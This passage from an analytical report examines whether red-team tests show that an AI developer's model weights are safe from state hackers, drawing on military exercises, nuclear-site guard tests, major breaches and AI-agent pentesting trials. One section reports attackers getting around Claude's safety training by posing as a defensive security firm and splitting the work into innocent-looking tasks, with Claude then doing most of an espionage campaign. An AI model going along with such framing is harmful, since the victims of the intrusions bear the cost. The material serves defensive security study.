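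Larkspur could instead draw each year's target from a list of six and tell only the testers and the few people managing the exercise. If the defenders can watch only one of the six closely, they will notice the testers 30% of the time on average, which is much closer to the true rate for the other five.

The testers have to know roughly what they are looking for, but not everything that Larkspur is measuring. Larkspur could ask them to find whatever a rival state would most want, and secretly place markers beside the weights, on its software build server and among its research notes. It could then check the logs to see which markers the team came near. With such a broad goal, the team would have less time for each location and would be less likely to find a way into any one of them. Larkspur might therefore alternate between a broad search one year and a single target the next, and give the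 weights more than one of the six places in the draw.

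## Government and military exercises that misled

Governments were testing their own defences with simulated attacks long before AI companies had model weights to protect, and official investigators have described several of these exercises in detail. Some exposed serious weaknesses even though the testers had very limited resources. Others produced reassuring results because someone needed the defences to look strong.

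### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 a red team from the US National Security Agency (NSA) attacked the American military's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba trying to damage critical infrastructure and take over military command systems. It could use only techniques and software publicly available on the internet, not the agency's own hacking tools.

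The team still cracked military networks, cut off services and altered emails. Because its tools were public, the Pentagon had to worry about many more attackers than the few states with tools like the NSA's. But the team members were NSA staff, and an amateur with the same software might have failed.

The exercise also included simulated attacks on power supplies, because the NSA could not lawfully attack real companies. As with a white card, the simulation tested how officials would respond, not whether the attack would succeed. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, says the exercise led directly to what became US Cyber Command, but adds that very little about the exercise is publicly known. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of the alarm came from real intrusions and how much from simulated ones.

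### Two people and one day

Sixteen years later, the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) reported that the Pentagon's small red teams were still quickly and repeatedly disrupting military missions during exercises, using tools from the internet. The report followed an 18-month study by a task force of independent advisers. According to Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013), the task force concluded that nobody could be sure the Pentagon's systems would work under "even a modestly aggressive cyberattack".

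The task force also concluded that the United States could not be confident in its critical computer systems against a "full spectrum" adversary, one that combines hacking with all its other military and intelligence capabilities. The exercises supported this conclusion without imitating such an adversary, because that adversary could do everything the small teams had done. But the exercises couldn't show how much more damage it would do, or which defences would stop it.

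According to GAO's 2018 report on weapon systems, nearly every major weapon programme that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an attacker could use to disrupt its mission. A team of two people got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, which is more than a one-terabyte AI model would take up after the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues reported.

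A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time testers take to break in is not a useful measure of security. A determined attacker can spend months or years on a system, so it matters little whether a password takes hours or days to break. A system that testers can break into in an hour is clearly weak. If the same team had needed three weeks, the system would have looked much better, but a state with two years could still have broken in.

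The testers also left many possible attacks untried. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. With so little time, teams looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find the others. They generally did not target devices without an internet connection or industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines. None of the tests that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. One weapon relied on its manufacturer's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Security concerns kept another team from attacking through classified networks.

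These limits matter mainly when a system passes, because if the testers get in, an attacker without the limits could too. If a flaw takes an average of 400 hours to find, a 41-hour test has about a 10% chance of finding it.

One weapon kept out remote attackers in its test, but not insiders or "near-siders" (people with physical access but no account, such as visitors touring a ship). If the test had covered only remote attacks, the programme could have reported that none succeeded.

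Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Some programmes had put off testing for fear that it would interfere with operations. Officials at one agency had no test results to support their confidence, so they listed the security controls they had installed. Test teams routinely defeated controls of this kind because they were badly configured.

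GAO did not choose its nine programme offices as a representative sample, and engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. Even so, GAO thought the known flaws were probably only a fraction of the total, because there was much the testers had not tried.

### The fleet that came back

In July and August 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that combined live troops with computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and over two years of preparation. The game was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly. The opponent was a fictional version of Iran, though the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes its regime as behaving more like Iraq's.

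General William Kernan, who led the command, promised reporters that the opposing force would be free to win. "This is free play," he said in a briefing quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, he decided early in the game to strike first at a fleet of 16 American ships. The simulated attack sank them.

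The organisers restored the fleet and restarted the game. They then ordered the opposing force not to shoot down aircraft bringing in troops and to turn on its air-defence radars, which let the American side destroy them. Van Riper also said officials had stopped him from using his own tactics and some of his weapons. The American side won, and a spokesman for the command said the game had validated the major concepts.

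The organisers restored the fleet because otherwise thousands of people would have had little to do, and the command would have learned nothing about the later stages it had spent two years preparing. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, a senior officer at the command, accepted that Van Riper had been constrained at times, but said this was necessary to keep the experiment and its live exercises running.

That is a good reason to bring back a fleet, and RAND's test that starts on the server holding the weights similarly skips the earlier stages. But the organisers should have reported the sinking and the later victory as separate findings. The sinking suggested that the fleet might be vulnerable to a surprise attack, although that evidence depended on how accurately the simulation modelled missiles and ships' defences. The victory showed only that the concept worked against an enemy that turned on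 its radars when told to. U.S. Joint Forces Command conceded in the final report that it had eventually constrained the opposing force so tightly that the outcome was scripted.

The planning documents had also made it hard for the concept to fail. A declassified memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), points out that the objectives used words such as "develop" and "demonstrate", which describe running an exercise rather than judging an idea. The analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not mention rejecting it. A company makes the same mistake if it hires a red team to "demonstrate" that its weights are secure.

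In an interview reprinted in Quintus Curtius' *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), Van Riper later told the television programme *Nova* that $250 million had, in a sense, been wasted. This is probably too harsh, because the early attack was a useful result and took up only a few days of the game. Most of the waste came from treating the scripted part as a test.

### The guards who had seen the plan

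The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, dismantles nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its owner, the US Department of Energy (DOE), tests the guards at such sites with mock assaults called force-on-force tests. Y-12 held one on 26 June 2003 to get realistic data for its security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

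Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the test's four scenarios. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The inspector general found that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations shortly before the test. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reported that both were supervisors at Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the guards, and that the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable".

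Guards had also received help in earlier years. *Cheating on security tests at Y-12 is nothing new*, by POGO, an American group that investigates government failures, quotes the inspector general's report on what guards had learned in advance. The examples include which building and wall the attackers would choose, what they were after and whether they would create a diversion. The Vindicator described evidence of cheating over two decades, such as guards putting up barricades before a test or abandoning their normal response plan to do better. Passing under those conditions was hardly any evidence that the guards could stop a real attack, because terrorists would not tell them the plan in advance.

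Without the simulations, the manager might have accepted the 2003 result as good news. If honest guards had a 20% chance of winning each scenario they were expected to lose and a 90% chance of winning each of the others, they would win all four about 3% of the time. If guards who had seen the plan would win all four 80% of the time, and the manager initially put the chance of a leak at 10%, four wins should raise it to 73%.

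An AI company such as Larkspur could use the same check by asking an outsider, before a test, to write down how far the testers are likely to get. If the testers do much worse than predicted, Larkspur should find out whether the defenders knew what was coming before it announces a clean result.

POGO also reported that a mock attack by one of the department's inspection teams had a very different result. In *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test*, it cited anonymous government sources who said the guards could not adequately protect the uranium. The department has kept many such results classified.

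### Three protesters and a broken camera

On 28 July 2012 three anti-nuclear activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12. They reached the building that stores bomb-grade uranium, spray-painted slogans on it, splashed it with human blood and hammered on its walls. They had no inside help and none of the resources of a state.

The site's security system had cost $150 million. According to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, a critical camera had been broken for about six months, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. Alarms went off, but false alarms were routine, and POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* says a single guard took 20 minutes to arrive. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) described failures at several levels, including "troubling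 displays of ineptitude" in responding to alarms.

A mock assault would probably not have revealed most of this. Guards who know an exercise is under way do not mistake the attackers for maintenance workers, and they take alarms seriously. GAO found a similar problem in weapon systems. One intrusion detection system correctly spotted the testers, but its warning light was always red, so its operators had stopped paying attention. When a team rebooted another system, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

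A month after the break-in, federal inspectors came to Y-12 to test the guards' knowledge and skills. The guards had the questions and answers to the written knowledge test beforehand, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). Contractor managers had received the material for review, and one manager passed it to two officers who were not authorised to see it. One of the officers, who according to a later account mistook the test for revised training questions, emailed it to shift captains as a study aid. A copy was later found in a patrol vehicle.

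Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that the inspector general found no evidence of intentional cheating but did not believe all the testimony. The contractor, the same company as in 2003 but now operating as WSI Oak Ridge, lost its contract to provide more than 500 guards. The firm should not have had the answers to a test its guards were about to take, whatever the officers intended. Larkspur would run the same risk if it asked its head of security to approve a red team's attack plan and then judged the head of security by the result.

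### How the Pentagon now describes the gap

DOT&E, the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, sends red teams into major military exercises and reports on their findings each year. In its report for 2018, as quoted by MeriTalk, it wrote that "there remains a gap" between these teams and advanced persistent threats. It also reported that some red teams were finding it harder to get in. DOT&E took this as a sign of better defences, but did not think the defences were improving faster than foreign attackers.

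A red team's falling success rate can also mean that the team is getting worse. In the *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter of its 2023 report, DOT&E described the Pentagon's red teams as under-staffed and said they had lost many of their experienced operators over several years. It also reported that defenders at several commands were stopping red teams more often. There is evidence that the defenders really improved, including faster detection, but a team that has lost its best people will also fail more often against unchanged defences. A comparison of one year's clean result with the previous year's break-in therefore needs to account for whether the same people did the testing.

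In 2023 DOT&E found the perimeter effective at most of the commands it assessed, but wrote that a persistent adversary was "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". Red teams that got inside were generally successful. The Pentagon could not independently test whether classified data stored in commercial clouds would survive an attack, because cloud companies limited access to their infrastructure. A small AI developer will probably find it even harder to get such access.

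DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), describes the gap largely as a list of things the red teams still need. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained red-team staff to meet growing demand, and for test teams with more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio links that carry mission data, and AI-based attack and defence, to help the Pentagon defend against advanced state attackers. After recent cuts to the testing workforce, DOT&E plans to study which skills are now missing.

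Even a fully staffed red team would face limits. DOT&E wants to widen the range of attacks that red teams can carry out during exercises, so that the attacks more closely resemble advanced threats "without creating undue mission risk". A foreign state would have no reason to avoid that risk, and in wartime it might want to maximize it.

Some of the newer tests are much closer to what a state would do. Ordinary exercises last one or two weeks, so DOT&E also runs long campaigns in which red teams quietly look for weaknesses and keep their access for later, somewhat like CISA's five months inside a federal agency. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E ran six of these campaigns and sponsored nine missions to test the physical security of military sites. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that would let an intruder get into the computer networks.

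Commercial testers may do better than the Pentagon's in some areas, because the Pentagon struggles to keep its experts and private firms may have more people who understand cloud systems or AI. But the Pentagon can authorise tests on its own bases and networks, and its intelligence agencies can tell its testers how foreign states operate. Since the Pentagon still thinks its red teams need more expertise to imitate those states, a private firm that claims to match those states should explain how.

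### What the exercises improved

The best evidence that these tests help is that, as DOT&E reported in 2023, commands almost always did better in later assessments because each assessment came with recommendations. In 2025 DOT&E also held events in which red teams and defenders worked together, and the defenders fixed some weaknesses almost as soon as the red teams found them.

Testing a system does not make it more secure if nobody fixes the flaws. GAO described a weapon programme that had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, so the next team used the same flaws to take control. Officials had worked out a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error. Some findings may not have reached the right people. The DoD Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012)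 concluded that the Pentagon's red teams did not report vulnerabilities effectively.

The Pentagon also issued or updated at least 15 cybersecurity policies and guides between 2014 and 2018, by GAO's count, and Congress required it to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether the weapons were any safer. Y-12 spent more than $50 million on physical security after the break-in, but POGO's *Y-12 drops ball on security upgrades* reported that the site had still not properly integrated its security systems.

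Some improvements may also be smaller than they look. In 2025 Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, an improvement that DOT&E credited partly to planned responses the Navy's defenders send out before each assessment. Crews who have just received those instructions are probably more alert than usual, so the Navy would learn more by attacking a ship that had not received them recently.

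## Well-tested organisations that states breached

Between 2020 and 2025, states broke into four organisations that knew far more about security than most. FireEye sold red-team services. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Microsoft had run its own red teams since at least 2014, and F5 makes equipment that protects other organisations' applications. The victims' earlier test results are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular clean result misled them. But the victims' accounts, and reports by people they briefed, explain fairly well how the attackers got in.

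### Ways in that an ordinary test would have missed

In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff saw an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff checked and found that the employee had not registered the second phone. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that more than 100 employees then worked almost around the clock on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the code of Orion, network-monitoring software from SolarWinds, and found an implant hidden in its updates.

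FireEye had let the attackers in when it installed an update from a trusted supplier. An ordinary red team would have attacked FireEye's own network and had no reason to take apart the supplier's software, a task Mandia said required very special skills. The operation breached dozens of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable, but FireEye's announcement came about nine months after the first infected updates. The American government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

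A test could still have examined what happened after the break-in. Testers given access to the Orion server (a "white card") could have shown what an intruder could reach from it. Clients can also test the check that exposed the attackers by having testers register a phone on a volunteer's account and seeing whether anyone contacts the volunteer.

The attackers stole the tools that FireEye's red team used to test its customers' security. FireEye (2020) reported that the tools contained no zero-days and applied well-known methods that other red teams also used. Many were already public, and the company did not expect the theft to improve the attackers' abilities much. It had an interest in reassuring its customers, and good testers can do more than their tools suggest. Even so, its assessment is unusually direct evidence of the gap between testers and states, because one of the best-known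 testing firms was judging how much its own tools would help a state.

Intruders entered MITRE through two zero-days in Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product that lets staff connect to an internal network from outside. *Technical Deep Dive* (Crumpton, 2024) dates the first evidence of the intrusion to 31 December 2023. The flaws let the intruders bypass the second identity check and enter NERVE, a research network. By 5 January they controlled its virtual machines. On 7 January they installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and created three virtual machines of their own, named in MITRE's usual style.

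Ivanti disclosed the flaws on 10 January. MITRE followed advice to upgrade, replace and harden the product, but the intruders had already moved deeper into the network. They took data out on 19 January, and MITRE did not detect the breach until April, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED*. Crumpton and Clancy (2024) explained in *Infiltrating Defenses* that some of the intruders' machines did not appear in the software administrators used to manage the network.

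The break-in required two zero-days that a normal test would probably not have found. But once inside, the intruders hijacked staff sessions and used a compromised administrator account, which are methods that good testers know. If MITRE had let testers start with access to the VPN device (a "white card"), they would have had a fair chance of reaching the virtual machines and showing that nobody noticed. Such a test might have limited the damage.

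One of MITRE's defences apparently held. The intruders tried and failed to move from NERVE into the corporate systems, and MITRE (2024) found no indication that its core network was affected. It also reported that the attacker had compromised more than 1,700 organisations through the same product. If the exploits cost $1 million to develop, that is less than $600 per victim, so even a research network could be worth attacking.

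MITRE had previously gone 15 years without a major incident, according to Urgent Communications' *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024). That record is less reassuring than it sounds. From that record alone, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free running time would give about a 6% chance of a major incident in the next year and a 40% chance of at least one in the next ten. The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

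### Ways in that a wider test could have found

Microsoft (2024) attributed the attack on its systems to Midnight Blizzard, its name for the Russian intelligence group APT29. The attackers first tried common passwords on a small number of accounts. They made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid setting off alarms. They guessed the password to an account in an old test environment, where logging in did not require a second proof of identity.

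From there they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes. They read the emails of senior leaders and security staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. The attack started in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024) reported that the group also reached source code and internal systems.

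In *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, the security expert Schneier (2024) asked how an old test account could have access to executives' emails, and wrote, "This is nutty." Microsoft acknowledged that its rules by then would have required a second proof of identity if the same team had set up a new test environment, but apparently nobody had applied those rules to the old one.

This way in did not require a state's resources. Guessing common passwords is a routine part of penetration testing, but testers could find this weakness only if they looked at the right system. Suppose a company has 2,000 old test systems, one of which is dangerous. If its testers examine 100 chosen at random, they have a 5% chance of including the dangerous one. The company could list every application that can open its employees' mailboxes and ask why each one needs to, which would take much less work than testing every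 system. Microsoft recommended a similar review to its customers after the attack.

F5 discovered intruders in its systems on 9 August 2025 and disclosed the breach that October. They had stolen parts of the source code for BIG-IP, its main product line, and information about flaws it had not yet disclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that people F5 had briefed said the intruders had been inside since late 2023, or about 20 months, and had entered through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. F5's staff had not followed the security guidelines the company gives its customers.

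These sources were anonymous, and F5 declined to comment. If they were right, an ordinary test of everything F5 exposed to the internet would have had a good chance of finding the weakness, especially if it was a known flaw. According to The Stack, F5's later repairs included better automation for tracking its machines and installing fixes, which fits the sources' account.

F5's customers face the longer-term danger. A state that steals a list of unfixed flaws gets zero-days without finding or buying them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that F5 had sent customers a guide to hunting for Brickstorm, the backdoor that MITRE had found in its own network. The Chinese state-backed group behind Brickstorm is known for stealing technology companies' source code, searching it for flaws and using those flaws against the companies' customers. The guide suggests that the same group may have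 attacked F5, but does not prove it. An AI developer could be exposed through a supplier such as F5 without any mistake by its own staff, and its testers would not know about the stolen flaws.

F5 also had to find out whether the intruders had altered its products, as attackers had done to SolarWinds's. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* reports no evidence that they changed its source code or the systems that build and release its software. Two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, supported this conclusion. A review with a specific question like this is better evidence than a general red-team exercise, provided the reviewers can see the relevant code and records. Even then, they could miss a well-hidden change.

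| Victim | Gap the attacker used | Did getting in take a state's resources? | Could a normal test have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye, 2020 | A supplier's infected update | Probably, given the skill and preparation involved | Very unlikely, though a white card could have tested what came next |
| MITRE, 2024 | Two unknown flaws, then three months unnoticed | Zero-days, which some criminals can also afford | Not the flaws, but perhaps the route onwards from the VPN |
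| Microsoft, 2023–24 | A forgotten test account and application | No | Yes, if the test covered old systems |
| F5, 2023–25 | Neglected software, then about 20 months unnoticed | Apparently not | Probably, if the test covered everything exposed to the internet |

Victims often call their attackers "sophisticated", which may be true even when the attack itself was simple. Russia's foreign intelligence service was capable of the SolarWinds operation, but three years later it got into Microsoft by guessing a password. The label "state-backed" in a breach report therefore doesn't mean that the victim was helpless.

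The table relies on hindsight. Investigators knew which of Microsoft's accounts had mattered, but a tester in October 2023 would have faced a huge number of systems that looked equally unimportant. Even if an ordinary test could have found the weakness, its chance of doing so might have been small.

Finding the weakness might not have prevented a breach, since Midnight Blizzard could have tried a supplier or a zero-day instead. But that would have taken the group time, perhaps used up a valuable exploit, and given Microsoft more chances to notice the attack.

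### Breaches that nobody has found

All four cases are public because somebody noticed an intruder and the victim disclosed the breach. Other intrusions last much longer. Paganini (2026), in *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying*, reported that unknown attackers had taken 130 gigabytes of government files over five years. That averages about 71 megabytes a day, roughly half of RAND's example output limit for a one-terabyte model. At that rate, a thief could take the 62.5-gigabyte compressed version of the model in about two years and five months.

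If defenders have a 5% chance of discovering an intrusion each month, 54% of intrusions are still undiscovered after a year, so recent years will tend to look safer than they were. Newly discovered cases may also take months to explain. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 4 December 2026) describes intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, but too little is public yet to say whether ordinary tests would have found the attackers' routes.

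Companies that are better at detecting intruders can look worse in public. FireEye found its own intruders and traced them to SolarWinds, while Mandia said the other victims did not know they had been breached until the police or a business partner told them. If FireEye had ignored the alert about the phone, it might have kept its excellent reputation for longer. Mandia also said that fear of lawsuits, falling share prices and bad publicity makes companies reluctant to share information about breaches. A company with no known breaches may therefore have strong defences, but it may also have failed to detect breaches or chosen not to disclose them.

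The published cases are probably also skewed towards attacks that leave records. None of the four victims reported a bribed employee, a break-in at its offices or altered hardware. Perhaps network attacks were enough. But investigators can reconstruct a network intrusion from logs, whereas an engineer who answers a foreign agent's questions may leave nothing to find. The absence of these methods from four reports is therefore weak evidence that states seldom use them.

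Nobody can calculate how often attacks succeed without knowing how many failed. Suppose states broke into four of 40 well-tested companies in five years. If each company faced one serious attempt, 10% of attempts succeeded. If each faced 100, the same four breaches would mean a success rate of only 0.1%. Undiscovered breaches would raise either figure. Outsiders know about the failed attempt on MITRE's corporate network only because MITRE investigated a successful breach elsewhere in its systems.

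These cases can't show that testing is useless. States have more reason to attack Microsoft than a small bakery that has never hired a tester, so a higher breach rate among well-tested organisations could reflect their value as targets. Earlier tests may also have closed hundreds of other routes and forced attackers to search longer. To estimate how much testing helped, researchers would need to compare organisations that face similar attackers but test to different degrees.

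A single counterexample refutes the claim that a well-tested organisation must be safe from states. FireEye and MITRE are strong counterexamples, because both had deep expertise and the attackers used flaws or suppliers that normal tests would have missed. Microsoft and F5 are weaker ones, because a defender of testing could reply that the attackers used systems nobody had tested properly, and that a wider test would have worked. That may be true, but a company that makes this argument must also show that its own testers covered its forgotten systems.

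Better data may already exist in Europe. Financial authorities there supervise compulsory red-team tests and receive reports of major incidents from the same firms. They could check whether firms whose defences stopped the testers had fewer breaches over the next few years than firms whose defences did not, after adjusting for each firm's size and attractiveness to attackers. They should also record who discovered each breach and how long the intruder had been inside, because otherwise a firm that never noticed its intruders would count as a success.

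## Whether AI-run testing narrows the gap

A company that hires one human red team a year learns little about how often attacks on it would succeed. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools and choose their own steps, can attack the same system hundreds of times for much less money, including at night and on holidays. That could fix several weaknesses of human testing. But states can run similar agents, and a testing firm that uses them still has no right to bribe an engineer or alter a chip.

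### Trials against professionals and on practice networks

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers tried six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among sub-agents and sorts their findings before reporting them.

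ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents were good at working through the network systematically and attacking several machines at once, but they raised more false alarms than people did and struggled with graphical interfaces.

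Existing agents such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. The software around a model, often called its scaffold, can therefore greatly affect how well it attacks. If a poorly built agent fails to get in, a better one using the same model might still succeed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on practice networks instead, where it knows every step of the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

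A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

These networks were small, and the agents started with access to them. No defenders tried to stop the agents. The agents also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a state that wants to stay hidden for years has to avoid doing so. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

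### Hundreds of attempts for the price of one engagement

At $18 an hour, $100,000 pays for about 5,600 hours of an agent's work, or 33 weeks without a break. The same money would pay a professional at $60 an hour for about 1,700 hours, or 42 weeks of 40 hours. The real difference may be larger because testing firms charge clients more than $60 an hour, though the client would also have to pay someone to check the agent's reports.

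A company can estimate a success rate from repeated attempts. Human teams could not feasibly run the 299 clean tests needed to put an upper bound of 1% on that rate, but 299 agent runs of 20 hours each would cost about $108,000.

Ten attempts are still too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have improved by less than the difference between the two scores. Sixty successes in a hundred would narrow the range to between 50% and 70%.

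Agents also make it easier to measure a test's detection power. Larkspur could plant a weakness in a copy of its network and run an agent against it 100 times, resetting everything after each run. Human testers would remember the weakness after the first attempt, but an agent can start each run with no memory of the last. Larkspur might learn that its agent finds a weak password in 95 runs out of 100 and a subtle flaw in the login software in only two.

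But 299 runs of the same agent provide less evidence than runs by 299 different attackers. Suppose Larkspur starts with a 70% estimate that a path exists. In half of the cases where one does, the agent has a 30% chance of finding it in each run, and in the other half it can't find it at all. Ten clean runs would lower the estimate to 55%. Another 289 would lower it only to 54%, because by then nearly all the remaining risk lies in paths that this agent can't find. Larkspur would do better to spend the money on agents built by different people around different models.

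A clean result from an agent also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted. If Larkspur tests only once a year, for most of the year it will face attackers with better models than the one used in its last test.

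### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that the AI model Mythos had, in testing, broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Rudd was not there to explain the claim, so the senators heard it second-hand. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official notice of the hearing, lists four witnesses, who came from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release. He therefore had reason to choose a striking example.

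Warner had been describing an authorised test, but after *The Economist* quoted him a few days later, social media users turned the quote into "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, said it would be a mistake to take the quote literally and the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Joshi seems to have been making an informed guess, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented these conditions as fact. Its headline also described the systems as the NSA's, although Warner had said only "our".

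An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account on 23 June. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

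The two accounts differ on whether Mythos broke in at all. Both leave out which systems it attacked, whether people steered it, whether it had source code and passwords, what counted as breaking in, and whether any defenders were trying to stop it. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so somebody presumably gave Mythos a starting point inside, much as a white card would.

If Warner's version is right, the result is bad news for those systems under almost any conditions, since a foreign service might get a foothold inside them too. It is much weaker evidence that Mythos could break in from outside. A company that Mythos failed to break into could still be vulnerable to a state, because an agency like the NSA has people, secret methods and access that Mythos lacks, and the NSA can use Mythos as well.

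### States already use agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

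Human operators chose the targets. Claude then searched the victims' systems, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. It did 80–90% of the work, and the operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

To get around Claude's safety training, the attackers broke the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. An AI company that wants to help real red teams therefore has to find out who is asking. Anthropic now offers some of the riskier abilities through a programme that verifies defenders, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

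Honest testers may have an advantage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found no malicious hacking with the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers Anthropic caught used weaker models.

But Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and a state can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. In one comparison, AISI found that such models trailed the best ones on hacking tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it could not say whether they would match the latest jumps. Some states can also get help from an AI developer's engineers. Tom's Hardware relays a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, possibly for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

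The most worrying state campaign in the 2026 report came from a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, the group that had broken into Microsoft. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents tested whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until none detected it, then prepared it for use again.

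Many human-run tests end when the defenders detect the testers. This operator would have responded to the first detection by starting another round. A company that stops its test there learns only whether it can catch one version of a tool, and AI has made the next version much easier to produce.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The group behind the 2025 campaign used about as many techniques as many medium-risk attackers, but it was more dangerous because it had built a scaffold that let Claude link those techniques into a whole attack. Buying the same model does not give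 a testing firm a state's scaffold.

### When both sides get twenty times the labour

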